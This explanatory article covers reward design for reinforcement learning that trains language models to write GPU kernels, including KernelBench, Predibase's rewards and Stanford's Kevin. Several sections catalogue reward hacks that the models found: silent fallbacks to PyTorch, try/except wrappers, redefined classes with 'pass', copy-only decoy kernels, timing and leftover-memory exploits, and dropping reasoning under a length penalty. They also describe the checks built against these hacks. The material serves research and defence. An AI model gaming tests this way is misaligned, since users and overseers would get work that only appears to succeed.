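# Reward formulas in open GPU-kernel reinforcement-learning projects, and the exploits each invited

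## How a generated GPU kernel is turned into a reward

Reinforcement learning for GPU kernels trains language models to write fast code for graphics processors (GPUs), the chips on which most AI models run. The model writes a program. A script compiles, tests and times it, and a formula turns the results into a single number, the reward. Training then makes high-reward programs more likely. Since early 2025, several teams have published their formulas. Several have also described how their models earned the reward without writing a fast program, and what the teams changed in response.

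### Kernels, CUDA and Triton

A kernel is a small program that runs on a GPU and carries out one operation, such as a matrix multiplication, or a fused group of operations. Most AI researchers never write kernels and instead use PyTorch, a Python library whose operations call kernels that experts have already tuned. Those kernels are hard to beat on a single common operation, but there is more to gain on a sequence of operations. By default, PyTorch runs operations one at a time, and each writes its result to the GPU's large, slow memory for the next to read. A fused kernel runs the whole sequence in one pass and avoids those intermediate writes and reads. *KernelBench* (Ouyang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes a model-written kernel that fuses a matrix multiplication with a division, a sum and a scaling step, and runs 2.6 times as fast as the PyTorch version.

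Most of the projects have their models write in CUDA or Triton. CUDA is NVIDIA's C++-based platform, in which programmers specify what each thread does and manage memory traffic by hand. Triton is a higher-level language embedded in Python, with operations on whole blocks of data. According to OpenAI's launch announcement, the Triton compiler groups memory accesses, manages the small fast memory, and schedules work inside each of the GPU's processors. The programmer still decides how to split work across processors, as in CUDA. *Dr. Kernel* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses Triton partly because its abstractions make it easier to check, while the code runs, whether the model's kernel did anything.

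### What a KernelBench task gives and asks

Most of these projects train or test on KernelBench, a set of 250 tasks. Each task gives the model a short PyTorch reference program, written as a class named `Model`, and functions that generate inputs of a fixed shape. The model must return a class named `ModelNew` that produces the same outputs using custom kernels. In the simplest example, the reference adds two vectors of 128 numbers. The answer is a Python program that stores the CUDA source of an addition kernel as a string, compiles it, and calls the kernel.

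Level 1 has 100 single operations, Level 2 has 100 short sequences, such as a convolution followed by a bias and an activation function, and Level 3 has 50 whole networks, such as AlexNet. The original prompt gives the model "complete freedom to choose the set of operators" it replaces, so the rules allow it to write a kernel for a fast addition and leave the slow convolution to PyTorch. Several later teams treated this partial fusion as a fault and built much of their work in response to it.

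KernelBench ranks models by a metric called fast_p, the share of tasks on which the answer is correct and its speedup exceeds a threshold p:

$$\text{fast}_p = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}(\text{correct}_i \wedge \text{speedup}_i > p)$$

Speedup is the reference's run time divided by the generated kernel's. A kernel that takes 1 ms where the reference takes 2 ms has a speedup of 2.0, and a speedup of 0.6 means the kernel is slower than PyTorch. Fast_0 is the share of correct answers. In February 2025, DeepSeek R1 had the best single-attempt fast_1 on Level 2, at 36%. In June 2026, researchers presenting at PLDI, a programming-languages conference, noted that most frontier models now pass most of KernelBench easily.

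### From the model's answer to a speedup

The scoring steps run in much the same order everywhere.

1. A script extracts the code from the model's answer.
2. It checks the format, often by searching the text. Typical rules demand a custom kernel and ban certain PyTorch calls.
3. It compiles the code.
4. It runs the program. Faulty kernels can crash badly enough to damage the process that launched them, so Liu and colleagues start a fresh process for every evaluation.
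5. It compares the outputs with the reference's. KernelBench uses five sets of random inputs. The tolerance, in Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench* announcement, is 0.01, both absolute and relative, which the lab itself describes as generous.
6. If the outputs match, it times both programs. KernelBench runs each three times to warm up and then takes the mean of 100 further runs.
7. It divides one time by the other to get the speedup.

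The test in step 5 cannot prove that two programs are equivalent. To see how much that matters, Ouyang and colleagues ran 100 generated kernels on five inputs each and then on 100. Fifty kernels passed every time, and those with wrong values failed every time, so the extra inputs changed no results. This is good evidence about ordinary mistakes but weaker evidence about training, because reinforcement learning favours whatever passes the test, including code that an honest programmer would never write. The PLDI researchers call testing "hopelessly inadequate" for these kernels and found bugs that the fixed test suite had missed.

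The tolerance also lets some incorrect kernels pass. If a task's correct outputs all lie between −0.01 and 0.01, a kernel that writes only zeros passes. *Measuring Automated Kernel Engineering* (2025), from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, removed such tasks because rounding errors obscure the signal.

Timing overhead and the choice of baseline can also distort a reward based on speedup. Starting a kernel takes a fixed amount of time, which can far exceed the computation time on a very short task. KernelBench's ReLU activation task originally took 0.013 ms. Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* update enlarged its inputs until it took 6.97 ms, so that a good kernel and a naive one would show different times. DeepSeek R1 beat PyTorch's default mode on 12% of Level 1 tasks, but it beat `torch.compile`, PyTorch's optimizing compiler, on 38%, because the compiler's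 overhead slows small tasks down.

### The general form of the reward

Most of the formulas fit one pattern:

$$R = g_1 \cdot g_2 \cdots g_k \cdot \big(c + f(s)\big) + b$$

Each g is a gate, a check worth 1 if passed and 0 if failed, so failing any gate makes the bracketed terms zero. The constant c is the reward for a correct kernel, s is the speedup, and f(s) is the speed term. The optional b is staged credit, a reward for reaching an intermediate step such as compiling. Fast_p also fits this pattern, with c and b at zero and f(s) jumping from 0 to 1 at p.

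*AMDKernelVault* (2026), a project on kernels for AMD's GPUs, uses every part. Code that compiles earns 0.4 and correct outputs add 1.0. For speedups of at least 1 the speed term is

$$f(s) = \min\big(0.375\,(\log_2 s)^2,\ 1.5\big)$$

A kernel that compiles but computes the wrong thing gets a reward of 0.4. A correct kernel gets 1.4 if it runs as fast as PyTorch, 1.775 if it is twice as fast, and the maximum of 2.9 if it is at least four times as fast.

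The gates usually check compilation and correctness. *MusaCoder* (2026) adds a gate against fallbacks, in which the code calls PyTorch for the work that a custom kernel should do. The designer also has to choose the size of c relative to the speed term. A large c rewards a safe, slow kernel well, while a small c rewards a slow correct kernel little more than a broken one.

When the speed term is the raw speedup over PyTorch, a kernel that runs at 0.6 times PyTorch's speed still earns 0.6, while a logarithm would make the term negative. *Multi-turn RL with Structural and Performance Aware Rewards for CUDA Kernel Generation* (2026) uses a logarithm bounded below at −0.5 and capped at a speedup of 16, and subtracts points for code that fails to compile or fails tests. A cap limits the damage from a bad time measurement, but it also discards real differences. In one KernelBench task, the reference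 multiplies a matrix by a diagonal matrix, which is mostly zeros, and a model legitimately achieved a speedup of 13 by skipping the zeros. The *AMDKernelVault* formula would reward that kernel no more than one with a speedup of 4.

Staged credit is the most contested part of the reward. The argument for it is that almost every kernel fails early in training, and a model that always scores zero has nothing to learn from. But even a small credit can have a large effect on training, depending on how the algorithm uses the reward.

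### GRPO and the importance of relative reward

Many of these projects train with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, or with a close relative. For each task the model writes a group of answers, often 8 or 16, and the scoring script gives each a reward. The algorithm then compares each answer with its own group. Answers above the group's average become more likely and answers below it less likely. The number that sets the direction and strength of the push is the advantage. For answer i, with reward r_i, group mean r̄ and group standard deviation σ, the original version is

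$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma}$$

and the variant from *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), called Dr. GRPO, drops the division:

$$A_i = r_i - \bar r$$

In both versions, adding the same amount to every reward in a group leaves the advantages unchanged. When all eight kernels are correct, the constant c therefore cancels, and only the speed term affects the advantages. If all eight earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that task.

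The division also removes the scale of the rewards. If one answer in a group of eight earns a reward and the other seven earn zero, the lone answer's advantage is √7, about 2.65, whether its reward was 0.1 or 10. Without the division, its advantage would be 0.0875 for a reward of 0.1 and 8.75 for a reward of 10. Staged credit is affected in the same way. If four answers compile and earn 0.4 each, the other four don't compile, and none is correct, the advantages are +1 and −1, the same as if four had been fully correct and four wrong. Setting a credit low therefore doesn't limit its influence in a group where no answer earns more.

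In *Kevin*, Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (2025) found that when a weak model could not write correct kernels for hard tasks, its cheating answers were probably the only ones with a positive reward, and reward normalization reinforced them disproportionately.

Dividing advantages by a group's standard deviation (σ) gives lopsided groups more relative weight, but evenly split groups still count for more. *What Broke & Why* (2026) uses a group that splits seven to one to argue that a small σ inflates the advantages, so that nearly decided tasks get the most weight. This is true of the odd answer out, whose advantage has a magnitude of 2.65, compared with 1.0 in an evenly split group. It is not true of the total update. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) proves that for right-or-wrong rewards, the size of a task's update is proportional to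 σ with the division and to σ² without it. By that rule, other things equal, the seven-to-one group moves the model 66% as much as an even split with the division, and 44% as much without it.

Dropping the division has a drawback when the reward includes speed, because large values stay large. Suppose there are eight correct kernels and the reward uses a raw speed term. Four kernels have a speedup of 1.0, three have a speedup of 2.0, and the last is measured at 50 because of a timing error. The table shows their advantages with the division.

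| Measured speedup | Advantage, no cap | Advantage, speed term capped at 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (four kernels) | −0.40 | −0.90 |
| 2.0 (three kernels) | −0.34 | +0.54 |
| 50 (one kernel, timing error) | +2.64 | +1.98 |

Without a cap, the kernels that really doubled the speed have a negative advantage, almost as low as that of kernels that gained nothing, so training makes them less likely. With a cap, their advantage is positive, but the mismeasured kernel still gets the highest reward in its group. Dropping the division instead of adding a cap would give the mismeasured kernel an advantage of 42.5.

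### Reward hacks and where to repair them

A reward hack is code that earns reward by exploiting the checks or the timing instead of doing the task as intended. *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* (2026) lists six types. In most of them, the code falls back on PyTorch to do the work and includes a decoy custom kernel that copies the result unchanged, produces output the program ignores, or is never called.

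A team can respond to an exploit by changing the reward formula's weights, adding a cap or removing a credit. This works when the formula gives too much reward for something real but unimportant, such as compiling. It does little against a fallback, which is a program that calls PyTorch instead of doing the work in its own kernel. The formula takes only a few numbers as input, and they are the same for a fallback as for a genuine kernel that only matches PyTorch's speed. Both are correct with a speedup of about 1.0, so any formula that rewards the genuine kernel rewards the fallback equally.

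Checks that run before the reward formula is applied try to separate genuine kernels from exploits. A search for forbidden PyTorch calls catches code that simply falls back to PyTorch. Checking that a kernel is present does not catch one that never runs, so Liu and colleagues record the kernels that the program launches. *MusaCoder* also treats implausibly large speedups as failures.

Other hacks exploit the timing and testing code, so they have to be fixed there. KernelBench's original test ran the reference first and the generated kernel second. The generated kernel could receive memory that still held the reference's correct answer, so a kernel that did nothing could pass. Baronio and colleagues fixed this by running the generated kernel first. In another case from the KernelBench v0.1 update, the kernel runs on one CUDA stream (a queue of GPU tasks) while the timer measures a different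 one and records a very short time.

The same update describes a check that can catch cheating without knowing the trick used, by comparing a kernel's time with the fastest the hardware allows. Multiplying two 4096×4096 matrices in the 16-bit BF16 format takes about 137 billion arithmetic operations, and NVIDIA's H100 chip can do at most about 990 trillion a second, so a kernel that does all the work cannot finish in under 0.138 ms. A faster time means that the program skipped work or the clock was wrong. The check does not catch a fallback to PyTorch, which takes well over 0.138 ms.

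## Predibase and a Stanford TileLang project: credit for code that only compiles

Predibase, which sells a service for fine-tuning language models, published one of the earliest of these reward designs in a February 2025 post. It had trained a model to turn PyTorch functions into Triton kernels. The post, which also appears as Rubrik's *Train AI to Write GPU Code via Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2025), is the company's account of its own work and invites readers to sign up for its product. The team collected working Triton kernels from GitHub, wrote matching PyTorch code and test inputs by hand, and trained on the resulting 13 PyTorch functions.

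### Three rewards, none of them for speed

Predibase used GRPO with three reward functions, each worth at most 1.

| Function | What earns the reward | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Format | Putting the code in the required tags, importing Triton, marking a function as a Triton kernel, using only real Triton operations, zeroing the output buffer, masking reads and writes so that they stay within the data | Fractions that add up to at most 1 |
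| Compilation | Running in a separate process without crashing, whatever the output | 0 or 1 |
| Correctness | Matching PyTorch's output | Share of test inputs passed, from 0 to 1 |

A well-formatted kernel that runs but produces only wrong answers therefore gets 2 of the 3 points. In early runs, pass-or-fail scoring gave the model little direction when its code was almost right, so the team added the compilation reward and partial credit to the format score. It also increased the number of test inputs from two to four so that the correctness score could reflect smaller improvements.

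The model learned the rewards roughly in order of difficulty. Within 100 to 200 training steps it reliably produced the tags and imports, and within 1,000 it earned most of the format score. Correctness rose more slowly, after the model had learned syntax and compilation. After about 5,000 steps, around 40% of its kernels for held-out examples matched PyTorch on every test input, up from nearly zero. The post doesn't give the number of held-out examples. It also doesn't isolate the effect of the compilation reward, because the final run combined it with the other partial credits and a new check against cheating.

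Predibase's *RFT in Action* gives a closer view of a run with a fourth reward, for speed. The model was Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, and these are its average scores on three tasks at epoch 10:

| Task | Format | Compilation | Correctness | Speed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeakyReLU | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.76 | 0.00 | 2.56 |
| Product of lower triangular matrices | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.00 | 2.73 |
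| Cosine similarity loss | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.70 |

The model passed no tests on the cosine similarity task but still earned 62% as much reward as on its best task. The high total does no harm by itself, because GRPO compares answers only within a task. But all the differences in reward between answers to that task came from format or compilation, so at that point the task could only teach the model to format its answers and write code that compiles.

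### The torch.sum() hack and the no-op test

Early in training, the model learned to fall back on PyTorch. When asked for a Triton kernel that computes a sum, it returned the result of `torch.sum()`. The correctness function rewarded this because the output was correct.

Predibase's repair was to run the program again with its kernel disabled:

1. Run the generated program on a test input and keep the output.
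2. Replace the Triton kernel with a no-op, a function that accepts the same call and does nothing.
3. Run the program again on the same input.
4. If the first output was correct and the second is identical, set the reward to 0.

Suppose the input is 1, 2, 3. A program that uses its kernel creates an output buffer containing 0, and the kernel writes 6 into it. With the kernel disabled, the buffer still contains 0. The outputs differ, so the program keeps its reward. The fallback returns 6 both times because `torch.sum()` doesn't use the kernel. The test doesn't rely on a list of forbidden PyTorch functions, so a fallback can't pass by calling an unlisted function.

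The example relies on the buffer starting at zero. Uncleared memory may still hold an earlier result, which is how a do-nothing kernel could pass KernelBench's original test. *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (2026) prevents this by keeping the reference output in memory until the comparison is over. In a no-op test, the same leftover memory could cause a legitimate kernel to be wrongly flagged as an exploit. If the testing code has released the first output, the second run's buffer may still contain the old 6. Predibase's format credit for zeroed buffers reduces that risk, but in the later run, a LeakyReLU kernel with an uncleared buffer received full format credit.

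The penalty may also have been weaker than it sounds. Predibase describes the no-op test as part of the correctness function. If failing the test zeroed only the correctness score, a fallback could still earn up to 2 points for format and compilation, as much as a genuine kernel with wrong output. Predibase reports that the model eventually stopped cheating because it gained nothing from it, but still noted a tendency to bypass the kernel in the later run.

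The test establishes that the output depends on the kernel, but not that the kernel does the work. The six hacks in *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* show the difference. If the program has no other working kernel, the no-op test catches four of them:

- a direct call to the PyTorch operation
- a kernel whose result the program discards
- a kernel in a branch that never runs
- a kernel that the program defines but never calls

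It misses the other two when the decoy kernel writes to a new buffer. In one, PyTorch computes the answer and a custom kernel copies it to the output. In the other, the custom kernel adds zeros to the answer or multiplies it by one. Disabling either kernel leaves the output buffer without the answer, so the two runs give different outputs and the program passes.

Models do find the copying trick in training. *iCoder-27B* (2026) describes a pilot run that rewarded correct output as long as a Triton kernel was present. Some answers used PyTorch for the computation behind a nominal Triton wrapper, and others launched a kernel that only copied values to the output. The team then added separate checks for kernels that never launch, kernels that only copy, and delegation to PyTorch, and gave any detected exploit zero reward.

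Partial fusion, which Liu and colleagues call "lazy optimization", also passes the no-op test. If PyTorch performs a convolution and the custom kernel adds the bias, disabling the kernel changes the output. Whether that should count as cheating depends on the task. *iCoder-27B* first applied its delegation gate to every task, but limited it to tasks that forbid delegation after the gate rejected valid KernelBench answers with real speedups.

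### TileLang: more code compiled, but correctness did not follow

A 2025 project for CS224R, Stanford's deep reinforcement learning course, trained a model to write kernels in TileLang. This is another Python-based kernel language, in which programmers describe operations on tiles, or blocks, of data. The reward similarly favored code that compiled, with a penalty of 1.0 for code that did not.

The share of answers that compiled rose about fivefold, to 45.6%. Correctness did not rise with it.

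This result is unsurprising given the size of the penalty. A fivefold rise to 45.6% implies a starting rate of about 9%, so the average penalty fell from about 0.91 to 0.54 per answer. The model could gain more than a third of a point per answer without writing any more correct kernels. Writing code that compiles also takes different knowledge from writing code that computes the right result. A compiler rejects a misspelled operation or a mismatched type, but it accepts a kernel that reads the wrong row of a matrix.

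In Predibase's project, correctness rose after compilation did, so the TileLang result doesn't show that training with staged credit always stalls. The two projects used different languages and training tasks as well as different rewards.

### The case for staged credit

The main argument for staged credit is that a weak model otherwise sees almost only zeros. *AMDKernelVault* calculates how often a pass-or-fail reward then leaves GRPO with no signal. If each answer is correct with probability p, the chance that all G answers in a group succeed or all fail is

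$$P(\text{no signal}) = p^G + (1-p)^G$$

If each answer has a 6% chance of being correct, about 61% of groups of eight will contain no correct answer. At 1%, the share would be 92%. Credit for compiling helps because some answers in an all-wrong group will usually compile and others won't, so the algorithm has different rewards to compare.

*AMDKernelVault* reports that giving 0.4 credit for compiling raised the usable training signal from near zero to about 44%. The starting figure is hard to reconcile with the formula, which leaves 39% of groups with a usable difference at a 6% success rate. A group with a usable signal can still produce a strong update that teaches the model only to write code that compiles, without progress towards correct kernels.

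*RLPF* (Jing, Cui and colleagues, 2026) provides a more direct test, using code generation in six languages, with CUDA a small part of the mix. Qwen3-32B was trained with very small stage rewards: −0.05 for an answer with no usable program, 0 for code that doesn't compile, 0.05 for a crash and 0.10 for a wrong output. A correct program earned at least 0.15, and a fast one much more. The model solved 54.6% of test tasks, compared with 39.5% when trained without the stage rewards.

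The stage rewards may have helped, but the 15-point drop is poor evidence of how much. A plain correctness reward, with no stages and no speed term, reached 50.0%. Removing either of two small speed bonuses, which have nothing to do with failed programs, also lowered the result to about 40%. All the runs used the same seed, and Jing and colleagues say the results cannot establish that any component is necessary.

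### The case against it

The objection to rewarding code for running is that the model may learn to write code that runs rather than code that is correct. Suppose a model can write kernels in two styles. Cautious kernels run 95% of the time and are correct 5% of the time, while ambitious ones run 50% of the time and are correct 20% of the time. With one point for running and another for correctness, as at Predibase, the cautious style averages 1.00 and the ambitious one 0.70. Training on that average would favour the style that is correct a quarter as often. The ambitious style scores higher only if running is worth less than a third of a point. *AMDKernelVault* gives 0.4 for running, which nearly closes the gap, with the cautious style at 0.43 and the ambitious one at 0.40.

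Baronio and colleagues dropped intermediate rewards from *Kevin* after the model over-optimized for compiling and executing.

Predibase's other partial credits carry related risks. Its correctness score gives 0.75 to a kernel that passes three of four tests, although a kernel that fails on some inputs is little use. *COBALT* (2026), a project on general code generation, found in preliminary experiments that rewarding the share of tests passed led models to keep writing partially correct programs, so it switched to a stepped reward. As for format, *A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation* (2026) found that format rewards often did worse than the unrewarded baseline, while rewards based on running or statically checking the code helped most consistently.

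Partial credit can also make training look more successful than it is. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) rewarded a 32-billion-parameter model according to how many tests its programs passed. The reward curve became smoother, but the model did not solve a larger share of problems by the end. The paper's explanation is that partial credit assigns different numbers to the same test results without giving the model any information about why a program failed.

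*MusaCoder* supplies that missing information differently. It gives a reward of −1 both to code that doesn't compile and to code that compiles but fails every test. A kernel that passes a share q of the tests, but not all, gets −0.5 + 0.5q, so passing half gives −0.25 and the score is always below zero. A correct kernel gets at least 1. When every answer to a task fails, the system can put one failed program and its error message into a new prompt and ask the model to repair the program. This gives the model an easier task without rewarding compilation itself.

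The other way to avoid rewards that are all zero is to start with a better model. *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* gives no credit for code that compiles but computes the wrong result. Before training, GPT-5 already wrote correct kernels for 43.7% of the test problems. If all tasks were equally hard, only about 1% of groups of eight attempts would give no signal at that rate. The team also tried smaller Qwen models, whose rewards soon levelled off.

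A weak model can start with supervised training on working kernels. In *AMDKernelVault*, skipping that step cut correctness on one Triton benchmark from 33.2% to 8.5%, so the compilation credit could not replace it. By March 2025, Predibase had also moved to training on supervised examples first, then on progressively harder tasks, according to its *The First Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Platform for LLMs* (2025). The company claimed that the resulting model had three times the correctness of OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 on KernelBench.

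## Kevin: 0.3 for correctness plus the raw speedup

Kevin is a model that writes CUDA kernels, and its training reward included speed with no upper limit. Baronio and colleagues at Stanford and Cognition AI released it in May 2025 and presented the work at ICLR 2026. They started from QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, and trained it on 180 KernelBench tasks, 90 each from Levels 1 and 2.

### The score and its weights

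Each kernel gets a score S:

$$S = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if the kernel is incorrect} \\ 0.3 + \dfrac{T_{\text{reference}}}{T_{\text{kernel}}} & \text{if it is correct} \end{cases}$$

A correct kernel that runs at 0.6 times PyTorch's speed scores 0.9. One that matches PyTorch's speed scores 1.3, and one twice as fast scores 2.3. Code that compiles but computes the wrong result scores 0.

The weight on correctness determines how much risk is worth taking for speed. Suppose a model can write cautious kernels, which are correct 80% of the time with a speedup of 0.6, or ambitious ones, which are correct 40% of the time with a speedup of 1.8. With a weight of 0.3, the ambitious kernels earn an average reward of 0.84 and the cautious ones 0.72. With a weight of 1.0, the cautious kernels average 1.28 and the ambitious ones 1.12. They tie at a weight of 0.6.

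Baronio and colleagues also tried correctness weights above and below 0.3 in small runs. With a weight of 1.0, the reward levelled off and eventually fell, and the model focused on writing correct kernels and didn't explore speed as much. The reward also levelled off with a weight of 0, which rewarded only the speedup of correct kernels. They concluded that correctness needs some reward of its own, but not too much.

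The evidence for 0.3 in particular is weak. In these runs the model had one attempt at each task, and under that setup the reward levelled off with a weight of 0.3 as well as with 0. The results therefore distinguish 0.3 from 1.0, where the reward fell, but not from 0. The paper compares the weights by their reward curves, which are on different scales because the weight is part of the reward. Comparing the trained models' correctness and speed would have been more informative.

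The team dropped intermediate rewards, which had produced kernels that only compiled. It also rejected a length penalty, borrowed from the developers of the Kimi models, that was meant to make a 14-billion-parameter model reason more concisely. Within 10 training steps, the model had stopped writing out any reasoning before its answer, and the reward had collapsed. Cutting the reasoning was presumably an easier way to gain reward than writing a faster kernel.

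### Credit across several attempts

When the model had one attempt per task, many kernels scored zero even though they needed only a small syntax or compilation fix to work. The team therefore let the model write a new version after each attempt, using the error message or, if the kernel was correct, its speedup. Training used 16 parallel sequences per task, each with four attempts, or turns.

The full reasoning from earlier turns would soon have filled the model's context, so the prompt for each turn contains only short summaries of it, along with the earlier kernels and their test results. Each turn is a separate training example and needs its own reward. The team considered giving each turn only its own score, but then an early attempt would get no credit for leading to a good kernel later. They also considered giving every turn the best score in the sequence, which would ignore what each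 turn contributed.

The final version adds up the scores of the current turn and all later ones, discounting each later score by a factor γ per turn:

$$R_t = \sum_{i=t}^{T} \gamma^{\,i-t} S_i, \qquad \gamma = 0.4$$

The alternative was to take the largest discounted score instead of the sum:

$$R_t = \max_{i=t,\dots,T} \gamma^{\,i-t} S_i$$

*Kevin-32B* (Baronio, Marsella and colleagues, 2025), a post on Cognition's blog, describes a sequence that shows how these rules differ. The task was LayerNorm, an operation that rescales each row of data by its mean and variance. Kevin's first kernel was correct but had a speedup of 0.6. A better division of the work raised this to 4.27. The third attempt used a faster way for threads to share their partial sums, but contained an error. The fourth failed because the reasoning ran too long. The fifth corrected the error and reached 9.61.

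The table gives the reward for each turn. Training sequences had only four turns, so the table illustrates the rules rather than recording the rewards Kevin received.

| Turn | Speedup | Score S | Sum, γ = 0.4 | Maximum, γ = 0.4 | Maximum, γ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.90 | 2.98 | 1.83 | 4.06 |
| 2 | 4.27 | 4.57 | 5.20 | 4.57 | 5.07 |
| 3 | Failed | 0 | 1.59 | 1.59 | 6.34 |
| 4 | Failed | 0 | 3.96 | 3.96 | 7.93 |
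| 5 | 9.61 | 9.91 | 9.91 | 9.91 | 9.91 |

For example, the second turn's sum is 4.57 + 0.4³ × 9.91, or 5.20. The last kernel comes three turns later, so only 6.4% of its score counts toward the sum.

This rewards a broken kernel only if a correct one follows, so compiling alone earns nothing. But the discount depends on how close a turn is to the success, not on how much it helped. The third turn introduced the idea that the fifth repaired, yet it earns 1.59, while the fourth, whose reasoning ran too long, earns 3.96. With the maximum and a discount factor of 0.8, both failed turns earn more than the correct kernel with a speedup of 4.27.

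The team expected the maximum to work better, because a user needs only the fastest kernel. But in its tests, the sum with a factor of 0.4 gave the best results over eight turns, though it was behind on the first turn. With fewer turns, the maximum with a factor of 0.8 did better. The sum may have done better over eight turns because it uses more of the information in each sequence. With the maximum at 0.4, for example, the second turn would have earned the same 4.57 even if all later attempts had failed.

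The sum also rewards repetition. If the model writes a kernel that scores 1.3 and submits it unchanged in all four turns, the first turn's reward is 2.11 under the sum, compared with 1.30 under the maximum.

The algorithm compares the rewards for all 64 answers to a task (16 sequences of four turns) with the same average, but the rewards for earlier turns include more scores. If all 64 kernels scored 1.3, the rewards for the four turns would be 2.11, 2.03, 1.82 and 1.30. First-turn answers would get an advantage of +0.94 and last-turn answers −1.63, although the kernels were equally good. Using a separate average for each turn would remove this effect. Baronio and colleagues suggest that a learned estimate of the expected reward might give a better baseline, but leave it to future work.

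### Why copying the reference paid

A program that only calls PyTorch is correct and has a speedup of about 1.0, so it scores 1.3. A correct custom kernel with a speedup of 0.6, like Kevin's first attempt at LayerNorm, scores 0.9. The PyTorch program scores 44% higher and, unlike the custom kernel, almost never fails.

That reliability matters even more than the difference in score. In the team's later tests, QwQ-32B before training produced a correct kernel in only 11% of its eight-turn sequences. The best kernel in each sequence had an average speedup of 0.08, counting failures as zero, so its average score was 0.3 × 0.11 + 0.08, or 0.113. Copying the reference would have earned more than eleven times as much.

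Training narrowed this gap but didn't close it. Kevin's figures on the same test were 46% and 0.40, for an average score of 0.54, less than half of what a copy would earn. Kevin would therefore still have gained from copying if the checks had been removed.

Lowering the correctness weight wouldn't help. With a weight of 0, the copy scores 1.0 and the slower honest kernel 0.6, so the difference is still 0.4. Compressing the scores doesn't reverse the order either. *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* passes its reward through a logistic function, which squeezes any score into the range from 0 to 1:

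$$R = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(1 + s - 1.8)}}$$

Here s is the speedup over PyTorch's compiler, and the formula applies only to correct kernels. A kernel that matches the compiler's speed gets 0.55, and one at 0.6 times its speed gets 0.45. The formula limits the reward for an extreme speedup, but a correct copy that runs at the baseline's speed would still earn more than a genuine but slower kernel.

### A lone success in a group of 16

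Copying was most common in early experiments with smaller models, such as DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. Baronio and colleagues say this happened because only copied answers earned a reward. The arithmetic of GRPO shows how strongly training then reinforces those answers.

Suppose one answer in a group of 16 earns a reward r and the other 15 earn zero. The average is r/16. The variance, the average squared distance from that mean, is

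$$\sigma^2 = \frac{1}{16}\left[\left(\frac{15r}{16}\right)^2 + 15\left(\frac{r}{16}\right)^2\right] = \frac{15r^2}{256}$$

so the standard deviation is r√15/16. The successful answer's advantage is therefore

$$A = \frac{r - r/16}{r\sqrt{15}/16} = \frac{15}{\sqrt{15}} = \sqrt{15} \approx 3.87$$

The reward r cancels, so a lone success has an advantage of 3.87 whether it is a copy worth 1.3, an honest kernel worth 0.9, or a much faster one worth 9.91. Each failure has an advantage of −0.26. Some software uses the sample standard deviation, which divides by 15 instead of 16 and lowers the lone success's advantage to 3.75. *SPPO* (2026) includes this correction in its analysis of GRPO.

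For k equal successes among N answers, *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the advantage of each success as

$$A = \sqrt{\frac{N-k}{k}}$$

With 16 answers, this falls from 3.87 for one success to 1.73 for four and 1.00 for eight. Training therefore reinforces the first few copies most strongly, when the model still has few correct answers of its own.

This explains why the strength of the starting model mattered so much. If a weak model's group contains one copy and 15 broken kernels, training can only move the model towards copying. A stronger model may also write some genuine kernels. If its group contains one copy, one genuine kernel with a reward of 0.6 and 14 failures, the advantages are 3.14 for the copy and 2.06 for the genuine kernel, so training makes both more likely.

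Once copying becomes common, training makes a correct custom kernel less likely because it is slower than the PyTorch code it was supposed to replace. In a group with twelve copies, one correct custom kernel running at 0.6 times PyTorch's speed, and three failures, the average reward is 1.03. The copies have an advantage of +0.53, and the custom kernel has an advantage of −0.26.

If all 16 answers are copies, they should earn the same reward and leave the model unchanged. In practice their measured times differ slightly, and dividing by the standard deviation magnifies those differences, so the update consists of noise. Measured speedups of 0.99 and 1.01, split evenly, give advantages of −1 and +1, the same as an even split between broken and correct kernels.

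Multi-turn training increases the advantage of a lone success because it compares 64 answers. If only one sequence succeeds, and only in its last turn, that turn has an advantage of 7.28 and the failed turn before it has 2.80. Each answer has less weight in a larger group, so the successful turn's total influence doesn't grow, but the attempts that led to the hack now also get credit.

The team first responded by switching to QwQ-32B, which could earn reward without copying from the start. It also found that each batch needed both easy and hard tasks. These changes made copying less common, but copying still earned just as much reward, so the team also needed checks that gave it zero.

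### Four hacks and the bans that followed

The simplest hack was to copy the reference. When asked for a custom ReLU, an operation that replaces negative numbers with zero, the model created PyTorch's own ReLU layer and returned its output. The team changed its test to give zero reward to any answer containing `torch.nn` or `torch.nn.functional`, the parts of PyTorch that contain layers and their underlying functions.

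In the second hack, the model wrote a real CUDA kernel but wrapped it in `try` and `except`, Python's keywords for handling errors. If the kernel failed to compile or crashed, the program called PyTorch instead. An answer whose kernel crashed therefore scored about 1.3, while a working kernel with a speedup of 0.6 scored only 0.9. The team gave a score of zero to any answer containing either keyword.

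In another version, the model first wrote a class with a CUDA implementation, then defined a second class with the same name that inherited all its functions from the reference. The second class contained only `pass`, the Python keyword for an empty body. Python uses the later definition, so the CUDA code never ran. The fix was to give zero reward to code containing `pass`.

The stronger QwQ-32B produced the fourth hack, partial fusion. On Level 2 tasks, it fused simple operations such as ReLU or a maximum and left the convolution to PyTorch. AutoTriton reports the same behaviour under a reward that ignored speed.

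Kevin's formula made this attractive. Suppose a convolution takes 0.9 ms and the operations after it take 0.1 ms. Leaving the convolution to PyTorch and halving the time of the other operations brings the total to 0.95 ms, a speedup of 1.05 and a score of 1.35. A first attempt at a custom convolution might take twice as long as PyTorch's. Even if it also did the work of the other operations in no extra time, it would take 1.8 ms and score only 0.86.

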